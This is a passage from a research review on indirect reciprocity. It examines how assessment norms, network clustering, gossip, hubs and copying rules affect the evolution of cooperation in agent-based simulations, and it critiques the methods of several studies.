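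If the helpers are instead discriminators that have good reputations and know that the defector is bad, the last discriminator still receives 25b but loses only 25c, because it refuses to help the defector. The defector gets nothing, so the discriminator is ahead by 25(b − c). In practice the gap is smaller under simple standing and stern judging, because the defector can briefly regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad defector on its other side.

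The control therefore shows that clusters of unconditional helpers cannot have produced the cooperation in the main results by themselves, at least under this way of copying. Clustering may still help discriminators, but measuring how much requires comparing the same assessment rule on a sparse ring and on a fully connected network. Even then, repeated meetings between the same neighbours could explain part of the results at the lowest degrees.

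### Which rules keep discriminators in good standing

Under image scoring, a discriminator's reputation suffers when it refuses a bad recipient. Unless someone makes a mistake, its reputation is therefore always a copy of its last recipient's. That recipient may also be a discriminator whose reputation was copied from someone else. The chain ends at an unconditional helper, who is always good, or a defector, who is always bad.

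Shunning has the same effect on discriminators, but it also gives unconditional helpers the same reputations as their recipients, since helping a bad recipient makes the helper bad. Any donor who meets a bad recipient can be good only through an observer's mistake. Under simple standing and stern judging, a discriminator becomes good whether it helps a good recipient or refuses a bad one, so bad reputations do not spread from recipients to discriminators.

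A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that assessment is public, that an agent who means to help fails 1% of the time, and that the observer records the wrong verdict 1% of the time. Under image scoring, if a fraction G of recipients are good, a discriminator's chance of being good after its next action is

0.99 × 0.98 × G + 0.01.

In a population of only discriminators, this must equal G in the long run, so G = 0.34. The table shows results from the same method for the other rules and for mixed populations with random matching.

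| Population | Good discriminators: image scoring | Shunning | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminators only | 34% | 34% | 98% | 98% |
| 90% discriminators, 10% unconditional helpers | 83% | 34% | 98% | 98% |
| 90% discriminators, 10% defectors | 9% | 9% | 98% | 98% |

The first row also holds on a ring of any degree, because every agent is in the same position and has the same chance of meeting a good recipient. Having fewer neighbours therefore cannot stop reputations from decaying among discriminators under image scoring or shunning. Degree can affect the outcome only through how the other two strategies are arranged.

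This fits the low cooperation that Sasaki and colleagues found under shunning, where a small minority of defectors ruins nearly everyone's reputation and unconditional helpers cannot repair the damage. It also fits the strong results for simple standing, the most tolerant of the four rules, and for stern judging with public assessment.

Of the two successful rules, only simple standing kept cooperation high when each agent kept its own list of reputations. Under stern judging, two agents who disagree about a recipient always end up disagreeing about the donor too, whereas under simple standing they do so only if the donor refuses to help. This tolerance limits the damage from private errors.

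### Why image scoring fails on dense networks

In the long runs with public assessment, cooperation under image scoring peaked at about 64 neighbours. An agent with that many neighbours takes only 50 actions per generation, so it helps or refuses each neighbour less than once on average. Repeated dealings between the same two agents can therefore explain very little of this peak, and most of the return for helping must come from third parties.

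On denser networks, discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors replace one another in a cycle, and cooperation fails. The well-mixed theory explains this cycle. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, study a model in which payoffs depend on the state of a shared resource. When the resource stays abundant, the model becomes the ordinary donation game. Discriminators and defectors then earn the same if the share of discriminators is

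c / (b(1 − u)(1 − v)),

where u is the chance that intended help fails and v is twice the chance that the observer records the wrong verdict. With b = 5c and 1% errors, this share is about 21%.

Under image scoring, discriminators and unconditional helpers also earn the same at exactly this share, since the recipient's reputation does not affect what an act of help is worth to the donor. If discriminators are common enough, each act brings in more than it costs, and agents who always help do best. If discriminators are too rare, each act loses money and agents who never help do best. The cycle then runs as follows:

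1. Suppose discriminators make up 90% of the population and the rest are unconditional helpers. The helpers earn more, because they never damage their reputation by refusing, so their share grows.
2. The discriminators' share falls until it reaches about 21%. At that point all three strategies earn the same, and selection no longer removes defectors that arise by mutation.
3. Random changes sooner or later push the share of discriminators below 21%. Defectors now do best, mainly at the expense of the unconditional helpers, and they take over.
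4. Among defectors almost everyone has a bad reputation. Discriminators therefore refuse nearly everyone, and earn almost as much as the defectors. Their share can drift back above 21%, after which helping pays again.

Jiang and colleagues classify the mixture in step 2 as a stable equilibrium in an infinitely large population. It returns to the same proportions after a small shift between discriminators and helpers, but defectors can enter it without losing anything. This is a serious weakness in a population of 400 with four mutations per generation.

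On a ring with fewer neighbours, different stretches can be at different stages of the cycle. Discriminators surviving in one stretch can spread into a neighbouring one after defectors have taken it over, so the whole population doesn't have to collapse at once. This is probably why a moderately sparse ring does better than a fully connected population.

However, making the ring sparser also makes bad reputations harder to repair. At k = 2, a discriminator beside a defector directs half its actions at that defector, so it has a bad reputation at least half the time. Its other neighbour then refuses to help it and gets a bad reputation too. An unconditional helper's good reputation could stop this spread, but the nearest such helper may be far away. A discriminator with more neighbours has a better chance of meeting one. An intermediate degree may therefore provide enough contact to repair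 reputations and enough separation to keep cooperation from collapsing across the whole population at once.

Sasaki and colleagues found that the outcome under each rule also depends on the ratio of benefit to cost. The condition b/c > k cannot predict how large a benefit discriminators need at a given degree, because it applies to unconditional helpers under weak selection and a different way of updating strategies.

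### A longer memory on a square lattice

In the ring experiment, a single refusal can ruin a reputation. Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, instead let discriminators look at a recipient's last five actions. Their 2,500 agents occupy a square lattice, and each plays with its eight neighbours. Assessment is public and error-free. A generation again lasts 50 periods, after which each agent compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour.

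A discriminator marks each of the recipient's five actions 1 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. The recipient's score is 0.165 times the latest mark plus 0.835 times the average of all five. Xia and colleagues took these weights from a laboratory experiment with people. If the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, in order from oldest to latest, the score is 0.165 + 0.835 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The discriminator helps if the score exceeds a threshold, which Xia and colleagues call intolerance.

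The best threshold differed greatly between the rules. Image scoring and shunning supported cooperation when the threshold was low, while simple standing did so when it was high. Stern judging supported cooperation only if the threshold was low and the benefit was at least nine times the cost.

Xia and colleagues explain most of this with a calculation that ignores which agents are neighbours. They calculate each strategy's average score from the share of all actions that are acts of help. The table gives the results when this share is one half.

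| Rule | Unconditional helper | Discriminator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shunning | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stern judging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A useful threshold must lie above the defectors' score and below the discriminators' score. Under image scoring it can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and under shunning between 0 and 0.25. Simple standing needs a higher threshold, between 0.5 and 0.75, because defectors earn good marks by refusing one another. Under stern judging all three strategies have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

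The poor result for stern judging also has another cause. In this model, a donor's mark depends on whether the recipient last helped or refused, not on whether the recipient was good. A discriminator that has just refused a defector therefore counts as a defector in the next encounter, and under stern judging anyone who helps it gets a bad mark, even though its refusal was justified. The version of stern judging used in the ring experiment would protect this discriminator's reputation, so the two results do not conflict.

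Shunning also did much better here than on the ring. In one run with b = 9, c = 1 and a threshold of 0.2, defectors disappeared after about 100 generations. A recipient could pass this threshold with any two good actions out of five, or with one if it was the latest. In another run, with b = 4 and a threshold of 0.9, discriminators and defectors dominated after ten generations, and neither helped anyone. Berger and Grüne similarly found that, under image scoring in a well-mixed population, a discriminator that excuses some refusals prevents mistakes from spreading. At least part of shunning's improvement therefore comes from tolerance and not from the shape of the network.

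The lattice seems to matter most in the one case where stern judging succeeded. With a low threshold, discriminators help nearly everyone, including defectors, so reputation contributes little to cooperation. The calculation without neighbours predicts that defectors will win in this case. On the lattice, however, cooperation survived at high benefits, which Xia and colleagues attribute to cooperative clusters.

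### When agents judge by different rules

In all these simulations, every discriminator in a run uses the same assessment rule. Yamamoto (2019), in *An analysis of co-evolution dynamics of norms and cooperation in regular networks*, lets several norms coexist and evolve together with cooperation. On high-degree networks, cooperation could not evolve without norms that earlier theorists had considered unable to sustain it.

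A norm can help cooperation start without being able to maintain it, so this does not necessarily contradict the results for single rules. The related study *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation* found that shunning and image scoring, which it called pioneer norms, were necessary for cooperation to emerge. Simple standing, the keystone norm, was the only one necessary to maintain cooperation.

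In a population of defectors with public assessment and 1% errors, how often a single discriminator helps depends on the assessment rule. Under image scoring and shunning, only about 1% of the defectors have a good reputation at any time, all through observers' mistakes. The discriminator therefore helps in about one of every 100 encounters as a donor, or one of every 200 overall if it is the recipient in half of them. Under simple standing and stern judging, defectors become good by refusing to help bad recipients, so half of them are good at any time. The discriminator then helps half of the defectors it meets as a donor and loses about 25c over 50 actions, compared with 0.5c under image scoring.

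According to the formula from Jiang and colleagues, discriminators need the same minimum share to outcompete defectors under all four rules. But below that share they lose far less under image scoring or shunning, so random changes can more easily push them past it. On a sparse network, a few discriminators can reach the required share locally if they are neighbours. In a dense network they meet the whole population, which may be why Yamamoto found the pioneer norms indispensable there.

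### What reputation decides in other lattice models

In the models by Sasaki and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues, discriminators use reputation to decide whom to help, which is indirect reciprocity in the strict sense. Many other lattice models use something called reputation for a different purpose, so their results cannot show whether indirect reciprocity works better among neighbours.

Hannelore Brandt, Christoph Hauert and Karl Sigmund studied an early spatial example in *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games* (2003). In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pool, and all members share the proceeds, even those who paid nothing. Members can then pay to punish those who did not contribute. Local interaction alone promoted contributions, and punishment increased them greatly. Cooperation was highest when agents also had reputations for being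 willing or unwilling to punish.

Reputation works as a deterrent. An agent who knows that its partners do not punish may keep its money, so agents have a reason to become known as punishers. Reputation made individual agents more opportunistic but the population more cooperative. It affects whether an agent contributes, but it records past punishment rather than past help, and agents contribute to avoid a fine. The result therefore supports combining punishment with reputation among neighbours, but provides little evidence on whether third parties help those who have helped others.

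In other models, reputation changes how strategies spread. In *Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012), agents use inferred reputations when deciding which neighbour to copy. Cooperators formed clusters and came to dominate, and cooperation exceeded what the spatial structure could achieve alone. Cooperation was highest when the factor governing the evaluation of reputation was moderate. In such a model, the strategy of a cooperator with a good reputation spreads because others prefer to copy it, even if its reputation brings it no extra help or payoff.

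Reputation can also change the payoffs. *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares a square lattice with small-world networks. An agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours determine which game they play, and the threshold between games adapts over time. On the square lattice, competing strategies coexisted for a long time. Cooperation became dominant more easily when the choice of game was highly sensitive to reputation, while the initial distribution of reputations had little effect on the final state. A good reputation is valuable here because it gives access to a different game. That may represent some real institutions well, but it is a different incentive from the prospect of help from a third party.

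The closest recent model to the original question has small neighbourhoods but no lattice. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into groups of n agents. An agent plays with a member of its own group with probability λ, and otherwise with a stranger. It helps strangers who have a good public reputation. Within its group it uses a form of tit-for-tat, helping those who helped in their most recent game with a group member. Actions in both kinds of game affect the public reputation, which follows image scoring.

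In this model, a population of such conditional helpers can resist both defectors and unconditional helpers, provided that groups are small and the two kinds of game are suitably balanced. Image scoring with strangers alone cannot do this. One reason is that the model requires an invader to earn more than the other members of its own group. When an unconditional helper helps a group member whom a conditional helper would refuse, it loses c and gives b to one of the agents it must outperform. In a pair, its only rival gets the whole benefit, whereas in a group of 11 each rival gets a tenth of it on average, so the disadvantage is much smaller.

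Kawakatsu and colleagues call the behaviour within groups direct reciprocity. But in groups larger than two, an agent may be responding to how another member treated a third, which by the usual definition is indirect reciprocity based on local observation. Agents use reputation to decide whom to help in both kinds of game, but the advantage over ordinary image scoring depends on combining small groups with a large outside population, which none of the ring or lattice experiments did.

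## Do clustering, long-range links and highly connected agents change the result?

Unlike a ring lattice, social networks usually have shortcuts between distant neighbourhoods and a few people with far more contacts than the rest. These features matter most for reputation when information has to spread along the links. In the ring and lattice experiments above, every agent could learn of every action in the population, so clustering did not affect who knew what.

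### News that spreads from neighbour to neighbour

*Indirect Reciprocity with Contagious Reputation in Large-Scale Small-World Networks* (Neumann, 2020) simulates image scoring on Watts–Strogatz graphs with up to 20,000 agents. Each agent keeps its own score for every other agent, from −5 to +5, and strangers start at 0. Agents use Nowak and Sigmund's twelve threshold strategies, which help anyone whose score is at least t, from t = −5 (always help) to t = 6 (never help). The six strategies with t ≤ 0, which Neumann calls altruistic, help strangers.

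Helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2. This is a harder test than the tenfold benefit that Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong used in *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, from which Neumann adapted the model. In each round, every agent acts once towards a random neighbour, and the news then spreads in three steps:

1. The recipient raises or lowers its score for the donor by one.
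2. Each of the recipient's neighbours hears the news with probability 0.5 and does the same.
3. Each agent that heard in step 2 passes the news to each of its own neighbours with probability 0.25.

After each generation of ten rounds, Neumann builds a new network and distributes the next generation's strategies over it. If the placement is random, as it seems to be, helpers cannot form lasting clusters, and the network can affect the result only by determining who meets whom and who hears what.

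Clustering helps because an agent's next partner is one of its neighbours. On a clustered graph, that neighbour is probably also linked to the agent's last recipient, so it has a good chance of hearing what happened. Neumann describes the starting ring as joining each agent to its five nearest neighbours, but the software counts five on each side, so the degree is probably ten. On an unrewired ring with k = 10, two thirds of the pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked. Summed over all three steps, the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour of the donor learns of a given act is about 64%. On a very large random graph with the same degree, the donor's neighbours are hardly ever linked to one another, so the probability is only about 10%, which is the chance that the neighbour was the recipient.

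Population size makes little difference to this. By the end of a generation, agents had opinions of 65 others on average in a population of 300, and 72 in a population of 20,000. With random observers, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, cooperation mostly collapsed as the population grew.

### How much rewiring altruists survived

With 300 agents and a rewiring probability of p = 0.1, all twelve strategies immediately settled at almost the same share and stayed there. At p = 0.2, the altruistic strategies fluctuated wildly and began to die out after about 20 generations. Neumann repeated the simulation at many values of p and found that altruists generally survived below about 0.2 and disappeared above it. The number of neighbours had no apparent effect. When the benefit was ten times the cost, altruists also survived on much less clustered graphs.

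Neumann then changed how news spreads. Making bad news more likely to spread than good news, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.375, had only a marginal effect. Making agents more likely to believe those who share their opinions had a large effect, and altruists then died out only near p = 0.4. In this version, news about an agent passes between two others with probability 1 − d/10, where d is the difference between their scores for that agent, and the probability is kept between 0.2 and 0.8.

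It is doubtful whether agreement itself helped. At the start of a generation nobody has an opinion about anyone, so all agents agree and news passes with probability 0.8 at both steps, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 in the standard version. Two agents have to disagree by more than five points before news passes between them less easily than in step 2 of the standard version. This variant therefore spreads much more news, which could explain the result even if shared opinions played no role.

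### Did selection act on the strategies?

Neumann's largest population had 20,000 agents, with p = 0.05. After 100 generations, about 8.1% of the agents had the strategy that always helps, and about 8.4% had the one that never helps. Neumann concludes that altruism is viable and stable at this size, although pure egoism does best. But we would also expect these shares if selection hardly affected the strategies, since twelve equally successful strategies would have 8.3% each.

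The way strategies reproduce makes this likely. The program averages the payoffs of all agents with a given strategy and, to limit the influence of outliers, converts the average x into a weight using the inverse logit function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). It then divides the next generation among the strategies in proportion to their weights. The function is almost flat at high payoffs, so a 60% increase in average payoff, from 5 to 8, increases a strategy's weight by only 0.6%, from 0.9933 to 0.9997.

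This small advantage also doesn't build up over time. In most evolutionary models, a strategy's next share depends on its current share multiplied by its relative success, so an edge of 0.6% per generation would make one strategy almost twice as common as another after 100 generations. In the procedure that Neumann's appendix describes, the current share has no direct effect. As long as all the average payoffs are high enough, every generation starts with nearly equal shares, whatever happened before. This would explain why the strategies converged immediately at p = 0.1, and why Neumann saw no change when extending a simulation to 10,000 generations.

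The rules give a rough estimate of what the two extreme strategies earn when all twelve are equally common. An agent that always helps loses 10 per generation by helping. It is the recipient about ten times and gains 2 each time it is helped. If its partners have heard nothing about it, six of the twelve strategies help it. That number rises by one for each point of good reputation and falls by one for each point of bad reputation.

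| Partners' average score for the agent | Payoff if it always helps | Weight | Payoff if it never helps | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.00 |
| +1 for a helper, −1 for a defector | 1.7 | 0.84 | 8.3 | 1.00 |
| +2 for a helper, −2 for a defector | 3.3 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 1.00 |
| +3 for a helper, −3 for a defector | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.99 |

The shares in the third row are close to the 8.1% and 8.4% that Neumann reports, even though the defectors in that row earn twice as much as the helpers. In a model with ordinary selection, such a difference would soon eliminate the helpers.

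The table also suggests why altruists die out with more rewiring. If news rarely reaches an agent's future partners, helpers are in the first or second row and have a clearly lower weight. As their share falls, everyone gets less help, and the average payoff of those who always help drops below zero, where the function is steep and selection suddenly becomes strong.

Neumann's simulations therefore support only the conclusion that clustering increases generous agents' payoffs, because their next partners are more likely to know what they have done. On the unrewired ring, neighbours hear of 64% of an agent's acts, so halfway through a generation its score is about three points from zero, roughly where helping and refusing yield equal payoffs. On a large random graph, the score is less than half a point from zero. But the survival of altruists among 20,000 agents is not evidence that selection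 favours altruism at that size, or even allows it to persist. Neumann has published the code, so others could repeat the experiment with reproduction proportional to payoffs and current shares.

One of Neumann's own variants suggests the same conclusion. Here the network stays in place between generations, and each agent passes its strategy on to its successor at the same position with a probability that depends on the strategy's success. If the strategy is not passed on, the successor gets one by the original method. Altruistic strategies died out at much lower levels of rewiring than in the original model, even though neighbours with the same strategy could now stay together. They lasted until about p = 0.15 only when agents also believed those who shared their opinions. This is possibly because a strategy's current share matters again in this version, so differences in success can build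 up.

### Clustering without the other changes

Rewiring a ring reduces clustering, but it also shortens the paths between agents and gives some agents more neighbours than others. *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (David-Barrett, 2022) keeps the number of neighbours equal by comparing all 59 connected graphs in which ten agents have four neighbours each. Clustering in these graphs ranges from 0 to 70%.

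One of the ten agents is a cheater and the others are cooperators. Agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. A cooperator refuses to cooperate with anyone who has cheated it, or whom enough of its trusted neighbours regard as a cheater. Only neighbours shared by both players can have a first-hand opinion, so gossip requires closed triangles. David-Barrett measured how many interactions it took before cooperators earned more than the cheater, and found that it took fewer in more clustered graphs. When clustering exceeded about 30%, cheating became unprofitable before the cheater had met all its neighbours.

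This is better evidence for the effect of clustering than Neumann's final shares, because it compares payoffs directly. But the strategies are fixed, so it can show only whether cooperation is advantageous once it exists, not whether it can spread. With one cooperator among nine cheaters, cooperation was never advantageous, however long the game lasted. The graphs also differ in path length as well as clustering, even when the number of agents and the degree are the same.

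In *Evolutionary Reputation Games On Social Networks*, Avin and Dayan-Rosenman (2007) let strategies evolve in a model of indirect reciprocity on networks that all had short average paths but differed in clustering. More clustering promoted cooperation, as they expected, but it also unexpectedly slowed convergence. They describe a trade-off between memory and convergence time. Agents on a less clustered network have to remember more interactions or keep track of more individuals, but the population reaches a cooperative equilibrium sooner. On a more clustered network, agents with poorer memories may still reach cooperation if they have enough time.

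This trade-off matters when agents join and leave the population. If they tend to leave before cooperation develops, the additional clustering may be of little use. Avin and Dayan-Rosenman connect their result with observations that human groups which succeed without formal enforcement tend to be highly clustered, while groups whose membership changes rapidly tend not to be.

Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether it matters where an agent gets its information. They let two strategies compete on random graphs with 240 agents and an average degree of about 24. Connected reciprocity copies what the partner last did to a neighbour that both agents share, while unconnected reciprocity copies what the partner last did to any of the partner's neighbours. Both strategies use the same kind of information about a single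 past action, so they differ only in its source.

Connected reciprocity won in most cases, often even when it started as the rarer strategy. Righi and Takács argue that agents in a closed triangle can all punish one another within a step or two, whereas a distant source of information will never meet the agent who uses it. The advantage was smaller on a lattice made of groups of four, with one outside link per agent. Most of a partner's neighbours there are shared neighbours, so the supposedly unconnected strategy also relied mostly on local information.

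Both strategies lost to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action towards the agent, as long as agents using tit-for-tat had perfect memory. When they sometimes forgot a partner's last action, connected reciprocity replaced tit-for-tat. This limits how much closed triangles can add on a fixed network, where agents keep meeting the same neighbours and can often rely on their own experience.

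Clustering has a further advantage if agents do not believe everything they hear. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) suggest in their review, *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, that people may need to hear news about someone's reputation from several sources before they accept it. An agent in a closed triangle can check a report with someone else who knows the person. In Neumann's model a single report is always enough, so clustering might help even more if agents were sceptical. But two friends who repeat the same rumour aren't independent witnesses, and Takács and colleagues note that links to otherwise unconnected people are better sources of independent information.

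### When communities have too few outside links

Long-range links weaken local accountability in Neumann's model, but can also prevent communities from turning against one another. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Social Network Interventions to Prevent Reciprocity-driven Polarization*, simulated 1,000 agents divided into communities, with b = 5 and c = 1. After each action, a random neighbour of the donor judges it and passes the verdict to its own neighbours. Agents also copy their neighbours' strategies. Besides the usual three strategies, the model includes a paradoxical one, in which agents help bad recipients and refuse good ones.

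Santos and colleagues connected the communities by taking one link from each of two communities and swapping their ends, and varied the number of swaps. With eight communities, degree 6 and one swap per pair of communities, only 56 of the 3,000 links (about 2%) connected different communities. Under stern judging, agents then cooperated well within their communities but were mostly unwilling to help outsiders. With more links between communities, cooperation became general again.

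This is partly because "good" and "bad" are only labels. A community can learn to help those it calls good or those it calls bad, and separate communities may settle on different conventions. Agents under stern judging also came to condemn members of their community who helped outsiders. Cooperation within communities was lower under image scoring and simple standing than under stern judging, but fewer links between communities were enough to restore it across the population.

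This is compatible with the results in favour of clustering, because Santos and colleagues measure something else. Their global index measures how often one agent would help another if they met, across all pairs in the population, though most pairs never meet. With 2% outside links, nearly all actual encounters take place within a community, and most end in cooperation. The index is therefore largely irrelevant to existing relationships and more useful for predicting what happens when strangers start to meet, which even a community with strong internal reputations may be badly prepared for.

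*Gossip Agents* (2026) varies how far opinions travel through a network, which is separate from how far its links reach. The agents learn from rewards, form private opinions from what they see nearby, and exchange these with their neighbours by DeGroot averaging, in which each agent moves its opinion towards a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without reputations learned to defect, while those with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far opinions travelled.

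Reach did matter in Harvest, a game about a shared resource. When agents did not broadcast their opinions, outcomes were more equal, but they were the least sustainable of the versions with reputation and varied a lot between runs. Limited reach kept much of the benefit of spreading opinions without the lower equality that came with broadcasting to everyone. In Harvest, however, agents' rewards depend directly on their reputations. In indirect reciprocity, a good reputation benefits an agent only if others respond to it by helping, so it is not surprising that cooperation there was less sensitive to who heard the opinions.

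### Do hubs help by being watched or harm by being copied?

There is much less evidence about hubs. Neumann also tried scale-free and random graphs but left the results out, because clustering in those graphs cannot be adjusted in the same way. *Trust based attachment*, a later study of reputation and link formation, describes the effect of network structure on the spread of reputations as poorly studied. Takács and colleagues review many findings in favour of scale-free networks, but most of these come from models without reputation, in which neighbours copy a successful hub.

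Neumann's rules can at least show what would happen to a hub that defects. Suppose the hub has 40 neighbours, each with degree 4, and every agent acts once per round.

- The hub is the recipient about ten times per round, because each neighbour chooses it a quarter of the time. It acts only once.
- In ten rounds it can therefore refuse help ten times, to about nine different neighbours.
- If its neighbours do not know one another, the other 31 have no way of hearing about this except through longer routes, and those who help strangers will continue to help it.

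An ordinary defector with four neighbours refuses nearly all of them within ten rounds, but a hub takes longer because it has more neighbours. So when news is local and clustering is low, a hub is less accountable than other agents, and it receives far more help. If its neighbours are linked to one another, or if reputations are public, the hub is more accountable than other agents, because a single refusal can lose it the help of many partners and it has more help to lose than they do.

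Hubs can also spread news about others. An agent that helps a hub with 40 neighbours can expect about 20 of them to hear of it directly, compared with two if it helps someone with four. But this benefits the agent only if the news reaches its own neighbours, directly or through others, since those are the agents it will meet.

Copying successful neighbours can help defection spread. Righi and Takács compared a rule in which agents copy their best-performing neighbour with one in which they copy any neighbour who does better than they do. Under the first rule, and without tit-for-tat, large populations ended in defection. High densities also favoured defectors who exploited many partners. Under the second rule, cooperation increased with density and remained possible in large populations, because the most successful defectors attracted fewer imitators. The number of neighbours varied only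 moderately on these random graphs, from 15 to 33 for most agents, so the result is indirect evidence about real hubs. But it suggests that a hub's influence on reputation strategies depends as much on the copying rule as on how many others observe it.

### Groups of three or more

On an ordinary network, all interactions are between pairs. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a higher-order network, in which three linked agents can form either three separate pairs or a group. In a group, the payoffs between two agents depend on whether the third treats them both alike. The networks had 500 agents and grew by preferential attachment, so some agents had many more links than others.

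Each agent rates a neighbour by combining its own experience with the average rating from their shared neighbours. It then considers copying the neighbour it rates highest. First-hand ratings supported cooperation better than second-hand ones, which Du and colleagues say is because second-hand ratings respond more slowly when behaviour changes. Turning more triangles into groups increased the share of fully cooperative triangles when the temptation to defect in groups was low, but reduced it when the temptation was high.

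The second finding may be weaker evidence about groups than it seems. In the main comparison, the temptation is 1.2 in ordinary pairs, where mutual cooperation yields 1, but either 0.5 or 1.5 in groups, depending on the run. Turning pairs into groups therefore replaces a dilemma with an easier game at 0.5 and a harsher one at 1.5, which alone would raise or lower cooperation. Du and colleagues also divide an agent's payoff by its number of links, which removes the payoff advantage that makes hubs influential in other models. Reputation determines whom agents copy, not whom they help, so the model is not a test of indirect reciprocity in the strict sense.

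*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) models agents who play public goods games in groups, with a bipartite network linking each agent to the groups it belongs to. In this model, gossip combined with ostracism could be as effective as idealised image scores at supporting cooperation.

A norm for judging members of a group must cover groups where some have good reputations and others bad. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, searched for norms that keep cooperation stable in three-player public goods games. The 128 most robust norms all require agents to contribute if both of the others are good, and allow a good agent to withhold its contribution if exactly one of them is bad. Under 12 of these norms, a population can also get stuck in a second stable state where almost everyone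 is bad, because bad agents rarely or never find a group in which they could regain a good reputation.

Wei and colleagues draw their groups at random from an infinite population. On a network, with the same strictness, the effect of a bad agent would depend on its position. A bad agent in one group would stop cooperation only there, but a bad hub in twenty groups could stop it in all of them, even if every other member had a good reputation.

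## Which restriction does the work: who meets, who hears or who is copied?

In the ring model, agents play with neighbours and copy neighbours. In Neumann's model, agents play with neighbours and get their news through them. If cooperation rises in such a model, we can't tell from the result which restriction caused it. The effects are easiest to separate in a population without reputations, because only meeting and copying can then matter.

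### Meeting and copying without reputations

Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, placed the same agents on two networks. Agents play the donation game along the links of one network and copy strategies along the links of the other. Each agent has h partners for the game and g agents it can copy, and l agents are both. Under death–birth updating and weak selection, helping spreads in a large population if

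b/c > hg/l.

We can derive this by counting neighbours, as for the rule b/c > k. Suppose a helper and a defector compete for the place of an agent that has died. Copying makes agents similar, unlike playing together, so the helper has more helpful partners than the defector only among the agents it both plays with and copies. On average it has l/g more. The helper therefore gains bl/g but loses ch by helping all its partners, so it has the higher payoff if b/c exceeds hg/l.

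When the two networks are identical, the rule becomes b/c > k again. With four links per agent on each network, the benefit must exceed 4c if the networks share all four links, 8c if they share two and 16c if they share only one. If they share none, helping never spreads. Simulations with 100 and 500 agents closely matched the formula.

Unconditional helpers gain nothing if agents play with neighbours but copy anyone, or copy neighbours but play with anyone, because the population then behaves as if it were well mixed. Helpers benefit only if they meet the agents who share their strategy. Under death–birth updating, it makes no difference whether the playing network or the copying network has more links. Under the imitation rule, it is better to have few partners and many agents to copy than the reverse.

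### Sharing news among acquaintances

Reputations let agents respond to what others have done, so it matters who hears about those actions. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by social information*, Mohtashemi and Mui (2003) restricted only who hears. Donors and recipients meet at random, and strategies compete across the whole population, but agents learn about one another from their acquaintances.

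At the start of a generation, the n agents are divided into separate groups of equal size, and the members of each group all know each other. In each round, one random donor meets one random recipient. The donor and all its acquaintances then become acquaintances of the recipient and of everyone the recipient knows. The link is one-way because the donor has learnt nothing new about the recipient. A donor that does not know its recipient's score asks all its acquaintances whether the recipient has ever helped or refused them, and averages their reports. If none of them knows anything about the recipient, the donor assumes a score of 0. The scores and threshold strategies follow Nowak and Sigmund.

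Let Aᵢ be the average number of agents that an agent knows after round i, including itself, and qᵢ the probability that a donor knows its recipient in round i. Then

qᵢ = (Aᵢ₋₁ − 1)/(n − 1) and Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ + (Aᵢ₋₁/n)(1 − qᵢ).

In the second equation, a recipient who does not yet know the donor gains all of the donor's acquaintances. Averaged over the population, each agent gains Aᵢ₋₁/n new acquaintances.

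With 100 agents in groups of four, the average number of acquaintances starts at A₀ = 4. In the first round, the probability of knowing the recipient is 3/99, or 3.0%, and the average rises to 4.04. In the second, the probability is 3.1% and the average rises to 4.08. Growth is slow at first but speeds up, because agents with more acquaintances pass on more of them. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a population of loners, who start out knowing nobody. The last column gives the share of defectors who still have a clean record because they have not yet been donors.

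| Round | Donor knows recipient, groups of four | Donor knows recipient, loners | Defectors with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 9% | 2% | 37% |
| 300 | 45% | 16% | 5% |
| 500 | 86% | 60% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Mohtashemi and Mui ran simulations for a million generations with 52, 100 and 200 agents in groups of four. Each generation lasted ten rounds per agent, so an agent had about 20 encounters in its life. Cooperation evolved and persisted at all three population sizes. Nowak and Sigmund had found that only 18% of strategies were cooperative among 100 agents with the same number of encounters and ten random witnesses per act. Acquaintances who pool what they know can therefore make up for having few witnesses.

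Loners failed to cooperate in a population of 100, and larger initial groups made cooperation more secure. But loners could establish cooperation if a generation lasted slightly longer. The formula suggests that a small extension is enough because, in a generation of 1,000 rounds, loners reach any given level of knowledge only about 140 rounds later than agents in groups of four. In the first 140 rounds, about three quarters of the defectors reveal themselves by refusing to help, but among loners few donors learn of these refusals.

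The formula probably overstates how quickly knowledge grows, because it treats all of the donor's acquaintances as new to the recipient, who may already know many of them. In a simulation of 100 agents with generations of 10,000 rounds, the probability of knowing a partner approached 100% only near the end of a generation, whereas the formula gives 99.9% after 1,000 rounds.

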